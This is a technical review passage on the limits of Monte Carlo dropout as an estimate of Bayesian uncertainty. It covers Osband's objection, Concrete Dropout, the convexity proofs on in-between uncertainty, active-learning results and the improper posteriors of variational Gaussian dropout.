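One weight is the hardest case for dropout, since a single switch removes the whole prediction. Suppose instead that $K$ identical units share the output and that there is no weight decay. Each unit has the trained weight

$$m = \frac{\bar{y}}{Kp - p + 1},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average measurement, and the standard deviation of the output is $m\sqrt{Kp(1-p)}$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\bar{y} = 1$, this is 0.30 for one unit, 0.10 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred. The error in the average prediction shrinks as well, from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%.

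The formula for dropout's spread doesn't include the number of measurements, $N$. With a flat prior and noise of variance 1, the exact standard deviation of the output is $1/\sqrt{N}$, regardless of the number of units. Dropout's spread matches this only at about 11 measurements with one unit, 92 with ten and 900 with a hundred. Making the network wider reduces dropout's spread without adding information.

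### Osband's objection

Ian Osband, then at Google DeepMind, made this criticism in a 2016 workshop note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. He distinguished risk, meaning randomness in outcomes, from uncertainty about which model is right, and used a small linear network to argue that dropout doesn't measure this uncertainty. The same year, Osband, Blundell and colleagues reported in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that they could not get effective uncertainty estimates from dropout on a noisy regression task. They instead used the bootstrap, which trains several networks on random resamples of the data.

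Lemma 1 of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the general version of the argument. Suppose any network is trained with dropout to minimise an average loss plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged for every setting of the weights, so the best weights and the distribution of the random passes stay the same too. An agent that relies on this distribution can't distinguish seeing a data set once from seeing it a thousand times.

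The lemma assumes that the drop rate is fixed and that the penalty doesn't depend on the number of examples. Osband and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived", since real data don't arrive as exact copies. But two large samples from the same source have nearly the same average loss, so the argument still largely applies to ordinary data when the sample is large.

The second assumption is open to challenge. The weight-decay identity implies that duplicating the data without halving $\lambda$ doubles the ratio $l^2/\tau$, which changes the Bayesian model. One interpretation is that the noise variance has doubled. Twice as many measurements with twice the noise variance carry the same information about $w$, so the exact posterior wouldn't change either. On that interpretation, dropout's uncertainty is correct to stay the same, but only for a model that nobody intended to use.

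Scaling the weight decay with $1/N$ removes this loophole, but it doesn't ensure that dropout's uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. The one-weight table already uses the correctly scaled penalty, with $\tau$ and $l$ fixed throughout, and the spread there still grows.

An appendix by Osband and colleagues contains a result that doesn't depend on the penalty at all. For $K$ identical units, the ratio of the spread to the average prediction is

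$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pK}} .$$

Weight decay shrinks the prediction and its standard deviation by the same factor, so no choice of $\lambda$ changes their ratio. With $p = 0.9$ and 100 units, the standard deviation is 3.3% of the prediction before any data is collected and remains so afterwards. This result is stronger than Lemma 1, but it applies to a much simpler network.

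### Dropout rate, output size and noise

*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) derives the formula for $m$ given above, correcting the one in Osband's 2016 note. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula by training networks with 500 units on 3,200 measurements averaging 10. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in one data set and 10 in the other.

| Drop rate | Predicted variance | Measured, noise 1 | Measured, noise 10 |
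|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The variance of an average of 3,200 measurements is a hundred times greater with the larger noise (0.031) than with the smaller (0.0003), but dropout's variance barely changes. At a drop rate of 0.2, dropout overstates the variance by a factor of nearly 200 with the smaller noise and about 2.5 with the larger.

Unequal weights left by noisy training are a likelier cause of the gap between the predicted and measured values than sampling, which is Verdoja and Kyrki's explanation. Unequal weights raise the sum of the squared weights and hence the spread, whereas the million passes they used leave almost no sampling error in a variance.

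They also trained a nonlinear network on 32,000 noisy points whose true value was 0.5 everywhere. When the last layer had a bias, training drove the weights to zero and left the bias to produce the output. Dropout never switches off the bias, so the spread disappeared. Without the bias, the spread was constant at a given drop rate and larger at higher rates. On the same data, dropout can therefore give either no epistemic uncertainty or a good deal of it, depending on whether the last layer has a bias.

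On curves without noise, the spread grew with the size of the output, as it does in the one-weight model. The effect is strongest with dropout just before the last layer, so Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely in size. Their conclusion that more data make no difference rests on the formula, because their experiments vary the noise, the drop rate and the function but not the number of training examples.

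Osband and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on a simple regression task, varying the amount of data. As the data increased, the predictive distribution narrowed for bootstrapped networks but not for dropout.

### What this does to an agent that explores

Uncertainty that never shrinks is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent should try actions with uncertain outcomes early on and stop once it has learned which actions work best. Gal and Ghahramani's simulated agent showed signs of this problem when its improvement stalled.

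Osband and colleagues prove the point for a choice between two slot machines. One pays out with probability 1/2 and the other with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Thompson sampling with a reasonable posterior has a regret, meaning the reward lost by not always choosing the better machine, that grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays $T$. With dropout, all $K$ units that estimate the better machine's value are off together with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the agent then has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly. The expected regret is therefore at least

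$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,(1-p)^K\,T ,$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. (The printed proof has $p^K$, although it defines $p$ as the keep probability.)

For wide networks this bound is negligible. With $p = 0.5$ and 100 units, the chance that all the units are off is about $10^{-30}$. But an agent can still choose the wrong machine when only some units are off. Suppose the machines pay out with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and the agent estimates each with its own 100 identical units. Across passes, each estimate then has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, or about 0.05 and 0.06. The difference between the estimates averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the agent picks the worse machine about 10% of the time. It will still do so after a million plays, by which point it will have lost about 10,000 payouts.

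In the same paper, Osband and colleagues test a harder task on a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent falls one row per step and chooses between left and right. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that goes right every time reaches the reward. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. Dropout scaled badly even after they tuned the drop rate and tried drawing new masks either at every step or once per attempt. They propose instead an ensemble of 20 bootstrapped networks, each added to a fixed random network that acts as its prior. This ensemble solved large grids in time that grew roughly as $N^3$.

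Dropout's fixed spread does not fully explain this failure. Bootstrapped networks without the added random networks also failed to scale, although their spread does narrow with data. Osband and colleagues identify a separate problem in the usual squared-error training of value estimates, which passes no uncertainty from a later state back to an earlier one. That problem also affects other variational methods. The grid shows that MC dropout is a poor tool for hard exploration, but the two slot machines are the cleaner test of whether its uncertainty shrinks. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) cites Osband and colleagues' paper as the reason to put uncertainty on the data distribution instead of the weights.

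### Concrete Dropout

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), who defend dropout, agree in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed drop rate is wrong, because the rate has to fall to zero as the data grow without limit. Tuning the rate on held-out data is slow for large models, because each layer may need its own rate, and impractical for an agent whose data grow with every attempt.

Their method learns the rates by gradient descent, together with the weights. The first change is to restore a term that ordinary dropout training omits as a constant. For one layer with $K$ input units, the loss per training example gains

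$$-\frac{K}{N}\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This term is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so minimising it moves the drop rate towards that value. Fitting the data favours a lower rate, because random masks make the fit worse. The factor $K/N$ weights the term, so the drop rate tends to be higher in wide layers and lower with large data sets.

The second change makes the masks differentiable. A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so a small change in $p$ usually leaves it exactly as it was and provides no gradient. Gal and colleagues replace the entry with a number between 0 and 1,

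$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right),$$

where $u$ is a uniform random number and $t$ is a small constant called the temperature. This is the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name. With $p = 0.9$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a value indistinguishable from 1, and $u = 0.05$ gives 0.0006. Only about 5% of draws fall between 0.05 and 0.95, so the masks behave almost like ordinary ones, but every value now changes smoothly with $p$. The code takes about 20 lines.

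### What Concrete Dropout achieved

In the most direct test, Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on between 10 and 10,000 points from the line $y = 2x + 8$, with added noise of standard deviation 1. As the number of points grew, the epistemic uncertainty fell, the estimated noise approached its true value of 1, and the learned drop rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

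That answers Osband on whether the uncertainty shrinks, but not on how much. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, describes the same experiment and plots the epistemic standard deviation on a scale from 0.6 to 1.1, so a thousand times more data cut it by less than half. Fitting a straight line by ordinary Bayesian regression would leave an average standard deviation of about 0.014 at 10,000 points. A network can represent many more functions than a line, so its standard deviation should be larger, but hardly forty times as large.

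On other tasks the method mostly equalled careful tuning by hand:

- On MNIST it reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as hand-tuned dropout. The learned drop rates fell as the training set grew and rose with the number of hidden units. They went to zero in the first two layers but changed little in the later ones.
- In labelling the pixels of road scenes, it scored 67.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct labels, against 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without dropout. Its stated confidence also agreed better with its accuracy. For this network, however, the entropy term included a factor of 0.01 that the derivation doesn't supply, so the learned rates partly reflect a setting chosen by hand.
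- In a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, it matched the reward that earlier work had obtained with a fixed drop rate of 0.1. Both the drop rates and the epistemic uncertainty fell as the agent gathered data.

The main practical gain is in computing time, because one training run replaces a search.

### Why a learned rate can be too high and then too low

Theory supports the claim that the learned rate vanishes eventually. For linear regression, Gal proves in *Deep Insights* that, with unlimited data, the best keep probability is 1. The approximate posterior then becomes a single point, as the exact posterior does. The proof doesn't say whether the two narrow at the same pace, and the model with identical units suggests that they don't. If $K$ units share one learned keep probability, and weight decay is negligible, minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives

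$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{N}{2\,\big(1 + (K-1)p\big)^2} .$$

For 100 units, noise of variance 1 and measurements that average 1, the results are as follows.

| Measurements $N$ | Learned drop rate | Dropout standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.062 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
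| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.001 |

The drop rate hardly changes until $N$ is comparable with $K^2$, then falls sharply. At intermediate $N$, the stated uncertainty is up to six times too large. This matches the straight-line experiment, where networks with 1,024 units per layer still had substantial drop rates after 10,000 points. The width of the network therefore helps determine when the uncertainty disappears, an effect the exact posterior does not have.

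Osband and colleagues had already acknowledged that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the limit but guarantees neither a convergence rate nor an error bound, and that assessment holds up. Lemma 1 does not apply when the dropout rate is learned, because its proof needs a fixed rate, but the approximate distribution still has the same two-point shape.

### Trends in larger networks

In deep networks with a fixed dropout rate, the spread often falls as data accumulate, as in Kendall and Gal's test on outdoor photographs, even though the linear examples suggest it never would. Training can reduce the spread in a deep network in ways that aren't possible with identical units, for example by distributing a useful feature over more units. New photographs also add information that duplicates don't.

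*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers, using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. With a fixed drop rate, dropout's epistemic uncertainty fell roughly as a power of the number of training images, as did that of deep ensembles and Markov chain Monte Carlo. How fast it fell depended on the method and the training settings. In a simple statistical model with well-determined parameters, epistemic uncertainty would fall in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, so quadrupling the data would cut it by 75%.

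Part of the fall in mutual information may come from the softmax rather than from a narrower distribution over the weights. Suppose the difference between two classes' raw outputs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the favoured class's score ranges from 0.80 to 0.93. If further training data raise the mean to 8 and the standard deviation to 2.4, the spread relative to the mean is unchanged, but the score now stays above 0.996 within one standard deviation, so mutual information would drop sharply. Regression outputs have no such upper limit, which may be why the objection is clearest there.

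The trend also depends on the training method. When Rosso and colleagues combined MC dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose neighbours also fit well, epistemic uncertainty rose with the amount of data. Model size mattered too. A variational method with Gaussian weights gave more epistemic uncertainty for larger residual networks, as they had expected, but MC dropout did not. In vision transformers, another type of image network, dropout's epistemic uncertainty fell as the models grew. They suggest that larger transformers learn smoother features, so different masks give increasingly similar predictions. The calculation with identical units is consistent with this fall, since its spread shrinks with width alone.

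A shrinking spread among the sampled networks' predictions doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimate is right, because the networks may all share an error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls disagreement between networks the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and argues that published scaling laws describe only this part. In its experiments with language model ensembles, the invisible part shrank faster, so disagreement captured a growing share of the total as scale increased. Those ensembles consist of separately trained networks, so the result may not hold for dropout masks, which all share one set of weights.

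## Is dropout more uncertain where there are no data?

Epistemic uncertainty should depend on where the data are as well as how many there are. A model should be less certain beyond the range of its training inputs, and also in gaps between them. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide test looked favourable partly because it covered only points beyond the record. Gaps are harder for dropout, and *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proved that a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can't be more uncertain between two groups of data than it is at both of them.

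### The proof for one hidden layer

Suppose dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The output for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_k z_k\, w_k\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the mask entry for hidden unit $k$, $w_k$ is its outgoing weight, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are its incoming weights and bias, and $c$ is the output bias. After training, only the mask entries are random, so the variance has the same form as in the example with three hidden units:

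$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = p(1-p)\sum_k w_k^2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_k \cdot x + b_k)^2 .$$

As $x$ moves along a straight line, $a_k \cdot x + b_k$ changes at a constant rate. The squared ReLU is therefore flat at zero on one side of some point and half a parabola on the other. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it. Adding convex functions with non-negative multipliers gives another convex function, so the variance is convex too. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

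$$\mathrm{Var}\,f\big(t x_1 + (1-t)x_2\big) \;\le\; t\,\mathrm{Var}\,f(x_1) + (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}\,f(x_2).$$

The right-hand side is never more than the larger of the two variances. If the random passes have a standard deviation of 0.1 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however far apart the clusters are. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, the variance halfway is at most 0.05, so the standard deviation there is at most about 0.22.

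The proof holds for any values of the weights, so longer training or a different weight decay won't help. Learning a separate drop rate for each unit won't help either, because it changes only the non-negative multipliers. However, the proof needs a nonlinearity whose square is convex, so it doesn't cover tanh.

With dropout on the inputs, the variance no longer has to be convex, but Foong and colleagues prove that its value at the origin can't exceed its largest value across any set of points that surround the origin. Practitioners usually shift their data to have a mean of zero, so this limit applies at the centre of the data.

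### Why the exact posterior can widen

The variance formula has no cross terms because the masks of different units are independent. In the exact posterior, the weights of different units depend on one another, which allows uncertainty to rise in a gap in the data.

If three hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and have outgoing weights $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, their weighted sum is a triangular bump of height $s$ at $x = 0$ that vanishes outside the interval from −1 to 1. If $s$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the output variance is 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = \pm 1$, where the data might be. If the three weights keep the same individual variances but become independent, the output variance is 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 8 at $x = 1$, so it no longer peaks at $x = 0$.

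*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper, explained this. To fit the data on both sides of a gap while varying inside it, a network must compensate for a change in one weight by changing others. Dropout drops all the weights leading out of a unit together, but any single output uses only one of them, so this doesn't help the network compensate.

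The workshop paper also tested whether the fixed first layer was the cause. With fixed input weights and independent Gaussians on the output weights, the variance was convex. When the Gaussian included all the correlations between the output weights, the uncertainty rose in the gap, even though the input weights were still fixed. The missing correlations therefore seem to be the cause.

A convex variance can be correct, as it is in exact Bayesian linear regression, so Foong and colleagues checked whether exact inference in a neural network behaves differently. They placed two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space and used a network with 50 hidden units. They compared MC dropout with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network becomes at infinite width. The references gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much less certain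 midway between the clusters than at the clusters themselves. MC dropout was as confident midway between the clusters as near the data.

They then set aside the usual training loss and adjusted the weights of a dropout network with 50 hidden units to match a target variance that peaked in the gap. The closest match they found was almost constant, too low in the gap and too high outside it.

### The companion result for mean-field Gaussians

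A mean-field Gaussian is subject to a looser limit that covers fewer lines. The theorem assumes a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which the biases have independent Gaussians too. Let $r$ be a point on the straight segment between inputs $u$ and $v$. If either of the following conditions holds, then $\mathrm{Var}\,f(r) \le \mathrm{Var}\,f(u) + \mathrm{Var}\,f(v)$:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $u$ and $v$.
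- The segment crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one input coordinate is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $u$ and $v$.

With a standard deviation of 0.1 at each end, the limit in between is about 0.14 for a mean-field Gaussian, compared with 0.1 for dropout. Since a mean-field Gaussian has no masks, binary masks alone can't explain the lack of uncertainty in gaps. The problem may also extend beyond the theorem's conditions. When Foong and colleagues placed clusters of data at random in a five-dimensional input space, mean-field networks were again too confident between them, on lines that the theorem doesn't cover.

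The usual regression benchmarks don't test for this failure. In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues made harder "gap" tests by sorting each data set along one input and holding out the middle third. On the building energy efficiency data, the log-likelihood of a mean-field network with one hidden layer fell from −0.75 on the standard test to −42 on the gap test. An ordinary network with no weight uncertainty fell from −1.0 to −68. Both gap averages have large standard errors, and on several other data sets the gap made little difference. The workshop paper doesn't include results for dropout on these tests.

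### What a second hidden layer makes possible

The limit on networks with one hidden layer doesn't extend to deeper ones. Foong and colleagues also prove that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can simultaneously approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function as closely as desired. This holds on any closed and bounded region of the input space, for mean-field Gaussians and for dropout at any drop rate strictly between 0 and 1, as long as dropout isn't applied to the inputs.

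Their construction for dropout uses two units in the second hidden layer that have the same activation $v(x)$ but outgoing weights of 1 and −1. In a random pass, the pair adds $(z_1 - z_2)\,v(x)$ to the output. This has a mean of zero and, if $v(x)$ is nearly free of noise, a variance of

$$2p(1-p)\,v(x)^2 .$$

The first hidden layer can make $v(x)$ large in a gap and zero at the data, which a single ReLU unit acting directly on the inputs can't do. At a drop rate of 0.05, a standard deviation of 1 in the middle of the gap requires an activation of about 3.2 there.

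Masks in the first hidden layer would make $v(x)$ itself noisy, so the construction averages the effects of many copies of the first-layer units. It similarly divides the mean among many second-layer units. With 100 such units and a drop rate of 0.05, their masks add noise with a standard deviation of only 2.3% of the units' total contribution.

This theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input. It gives no guarantee about the shape of the distribution or how the outputs at different inputs vary together.

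With dropout on the inputs, the corresponding statement is false at any depth. Suppose a network has a single input, which is switched off with probability $1-p$. Whenever that happens, the network gives the same output everywhere. If the standard deviation is below $\varepsilon$ at two points, Foong and colleagues show that the average predictions there can differ by at most

$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-p}} .$$

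At a drop rate of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions at the two points can differ by at most about 1.3. If the data require predictions that differ by 2, the standard deviation must be at least 0.16 at one of the points, no matter how much data is there. For arbitrary pairs of points, the bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows, because dropout has to turn off every input that differs between the points at the same time. Still, the full variational derivation calls for dropout on the inputs, while the theorem about flexible variances requires leaving it out, so users have to choose between them.

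### What training finds in deep networks

Training may not find a suitable set of weights even if one exists. To test this, Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the two-cluster data. They used a drop rate of 0.05 and set the weight decay to match the prior. At 300 points along the line between the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the infinite-width Gaussian process by that of the approximation. A ratio above 1 means the approximation is overconfident.

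Dropout and mean-field networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Greater depth didn't fix this. With a prior that allowed less variation, the overconfidence in the gap tended to be smaller, but the underconfidence at the data was worse. Because the errors go in opposite directions, multiplying dropout's standard deviation by a constant couldn't correct both. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, but it wasn't run on deeper networks, where it was hard to make converge, so the comparison at those depths relies on the Gaussian process alone.

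Foong and colleagues also tested whether a poor starting point explained the result. They first fitted the mean and variance of networks with two hidden layers directly to those of the Gaussian process, including its greater uncertainty in the gap. They then gradually switched to the usual training loss and continued for another 100,000 iterations. The extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared, and they conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause.

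For dropout, the training loss suggests why. With a fixed keep probability, the loss is the error at the training inputs plus weight decay. The pair of cancelling units described above, active only in the gap, don't affect the output at any training input. They therefore can't reduce the error, but their weights increase the penalty, so minimising the loss removes them. The loss has no term that encourages a wide spread where there are no data, so if one appears, it is a by-product of how the network fits the data elsewhere.

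*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the proofs but considers the result for deeper networks promising. On a synthetic data set, it finds little extra uncertainty in the gap with one layer, but shows that a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units can express it, so training doesn't always miss such solutions. This is weak evidence about dropout, however, because the KL term for Gaussian weights penalises variances much smaller than the prior's, and standard dropout has no adjustable variances to penalise.

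### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning, where a model chooses the examples to label next, can do badly if the model is uncertain in the wrong places. Foong and colleagues tested this on 11,934 measurements from a naval propulsion plant, with 14 inputs each. The data lie mostly along one direction, so many points fall between others. Each model started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The table shows the average RMSE on test data, where always predicting the mean would score about 1.

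| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | MC dropout, chosen | MC dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing by uncertainty reduced the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. With one hidden layer, choosing by dropout's uncertainty was three times worse than choosing at random, and with more layers it was at best about 10% better.

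The lack of uncertainty in gaps explains only part of this. Dropout sometimes selected points near the centre of the data, but its uncertainty stayed high at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept selecting more points there. Osband had criticised this same failure to learn from additional data. Foong and colleagues picked this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the results don't show how often such failures occur.

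### Regression with a hole in the data

Djupskås and colleagues found the flat spread on a simpler problem, with settings closer to everyday use. The true function in one dimension was $\sin(4x)$ plus a quadratic with random coefficients. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in the main comparison. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, with a drop rate of 0.15 on the hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs.

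The intervals from both references, the Gaussian process and the sampled Bayesian network, widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's 95% interval had roughly the same width everywhere at all three sample sizes, and in some cases it was narrower in the gap than at the data. With 50 points and the noise raised to 0.2, dropout's interval widened everywhere, but not especially in the gap. A network with two hidden layers can in principle represent the missing uncertainty, so this result again suggests that training is the cause.

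The two-dimensional test removed a circular region from the training data, so the model was not trained on the ripples there. The dropout network had two layers of 124 units. The Gaussian process became less certain inside the hole, but dropout's variance stayed constant and so gave no warning of its large errors there.

Networks trained from different random starts gave different average predictions, but each had much the same flat variance. Pooling their dropout passes helped because the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. The pooled networks resembled the Bayesian methods even more closely without dropout, which suggests that the useful variation came from the random starts rather than the dropout masks. Pooling also multiplies the training computation by the number of networks.

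The study covers only small networks, one family of functions in one dimension and a single drop rate. The sampled network used tanh units while the dropout network used ReLU, so the two didn't share a model or a prior. The two-dimensional comparison had no sampled network. In it, Djupskås and colleagues gave the Gaussian process 500 training points and the dropout network 10,000 so that both fitted the data about equally well. The weight decay was the same for 15 points as for 150. By the weight-decay identity, this makes the ratio $l^2/\tau$ ten times larger for the bigger set, so dropout approximated a different Bayesian model at each size.

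Foong and colleagues matched the priors, so their results are better evidence that the approximation itself is at fault. Djupskås and colleagues show that a practitioner can easily encounter the problem with ordinary settings. They say further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright, and in the published abstract they say only that its estimates "may not be as reliable" as those of traditional Bayesian methods.

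### Pockets of false confidence in a digit classifier

In image classification it is harder to see where the data end, because an image has hundreds of pixels. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, to reduce each MNIST digit to a point on a plane. They then turned points across the plane into images and measured a dropout classifier's mutual information on each.

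The map looked reasonable close to the training digits. Further away, it had what Smith and Gal call "holes", regions where the classifier was very confident about images that looked like nonsense, such as a meaningless shape it labelled a 2. In other large regions far from the data, predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low. The dropout passes there gave similar predictions, each spread across several labels, so the usual decomposition would wrongly attribute the uncertainty to noise in the data.

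Low mutual information isn't always an error, so we need a reference here too. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of map. The two measures were correlated, but in the holes dropout's mutual information was close to zero while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's was not. These holes are failures of the approximation, documented by one of the method's inventors.

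According to Smith and Gal, the holes appear because dropout describes the posterior around only one of its peaks. Even a small ensemble of dropout networks, trained from different starting points, covered some of the holes. Smith and Gal caution that such an ensemble matches the posterior only if the peaks are about equally probable and training reaches each equally often. Gal and Smith found fewer holes in an ensemble of dropout networks than in one of ordinary networks, so the masks helped in this test, unlike in the one-dimensional regression.

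The softmax may contribute as well, because it can hide a growing spread in the raw outputs if their mean difference grows too.

The maps cover only images that the autoencoder can produce, a small fraction of all possible images, and Gal and Smith hand-picked their examples of nonsense images classified with confidence. The maps and examples show that pockets of such images exist, but not how often a deployed classifier would receive an image from one.

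## Do continuous distributions over the weights do better?

Replacing dropout's binary masks with a continuous distribution over the weights fixes only some of the failures described in the last two sections, because the others have different causes.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Cause | What goes wrong | Methods with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with only two values | Some probability stays at zero, and a learned drop rate eventually collapses to certainty | DropConnect, Concrete Dropout |
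| Independence between units | Too little uncertainty in gaps between data | Mean-field Gaussians |
| Only one region of weight space | Pockets of false confidence far from the data | Most variational methods |
| Settings chosen by hand | The spread depends on the drop rate and the width more than on the amount of data | Any method with noise of fixed relative size |

The one-weight example isolates the effect of the mask, because a single weight has no correlations with other weights and the posterior has only one peak. The limit in the theorem on gaps seems to come from assuming independence, since a similar limit holds for mean-field Gaussians, which have no masks.

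### Gaussian dropout

Srivastava and colleagues proposed a continuous version of dropout alongside the binary one. It multiplies each unit's output by a random number from $\mathcal{N}(1, \alpha)$. Setting

$$\alpha = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

gives this number the same mean and variance as a binary mask whose surviving outputs are scaled by $1/p$. A keep probability of 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and 0.9 to $\alpha = 0.11$. If every weight has its own independent noise, the approximate posterior for a weight with trained value $\theta$ is

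$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\theta,\ \alpha\theta^2).$$

Gaussian dropout has no point masses, but the standard deviation is still a fixed multiple of the weight, $\sqrt{\alpha}\,|\theta|$. For $K$ identical units, the ratio of the output's standard deviation to its mean is $\sqrt{\alpha/K}$, which is the ratio Osband and colleagues derived for binary masks, written in terms of $\alpha$. Their objection therefore applies equally to Gaussian dropout with a fixed $\alpha$.

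### Variational dropout

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, proposed learning $\alpha$ from the data. They wanted the weights $\theta$ to train exactly as in Gaussian dropout, with no weight decay, so they needed a prior for which the KL term does not depend on $\theta$. They showed that only the log-uniform prior, $p(w) = C/|w|$, has this property. It puts the same mass on every factor of ten in $|w|$, so values between 0.001 and 0.01 count as much as values between 1 and 10.

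To see why $\theta$ drops out, write $w = \theta s$ with $s$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(1, \alpha)$. The entropy of $q$ contains $\log|\theta|$, and so does the average of $\log|w|$ that comes from the prior. The two cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}\log|s| - \log C .$$

This penalty falls as $\alpha$ rises, so it favours more noise, while the fit to the data favours less. In the one-weight example with 100 measurements, balancing the two gives the weight a mean of about 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.10, almost the same as the exact posterior under a Gaussian prior. Binary dropout with a learned keep probability gave a standard deviation of practically zero in the same example.

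### A prior that yields no posterior

The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite whatever the value of $C$. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) proved in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* that the resulting posterior is generally improper too, although some other improper priors lead to a proper posterior once there are data.

Their example is a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, $x = 1$ with label 1. The likelihood is $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the posterior exists only if the integral of

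$$\frac{C}{|w|}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

over all $w$ is finite. It diverges in two places:

- Near zero the likelihood is about one half. Every factor of ten closer to zero adds about $1.15\,C$ on each side, without end.
- For weights above 1 the likelihood is at least 0.73, so every further factor of ten adds at least $1.68\,C$.

Adding an observation with the opposite label would remove the divergence at large weights, because a very large weight would then fit one of the two observations badly. The divergence at zero would remain. Hron and colleagues show that it occurs whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w = 0$ for some weight $w$, as it is for the usual networks and likelihoods.

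Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights makes it proper but doesn't solve the problem. Hron and colleagues (2018) give a formula for the posterior mean in the logistic example with such a truncated prior. If the allowed weight sizes run from 0.1 to 10, the mean is 1.9. Widening the range to between 0.001 and 1,000 raises it to 72, and a range from one millionth to one million gives about 36,000. The cut-offs are therefore strong assumptions, because the mean doesn't converge as the range widens.

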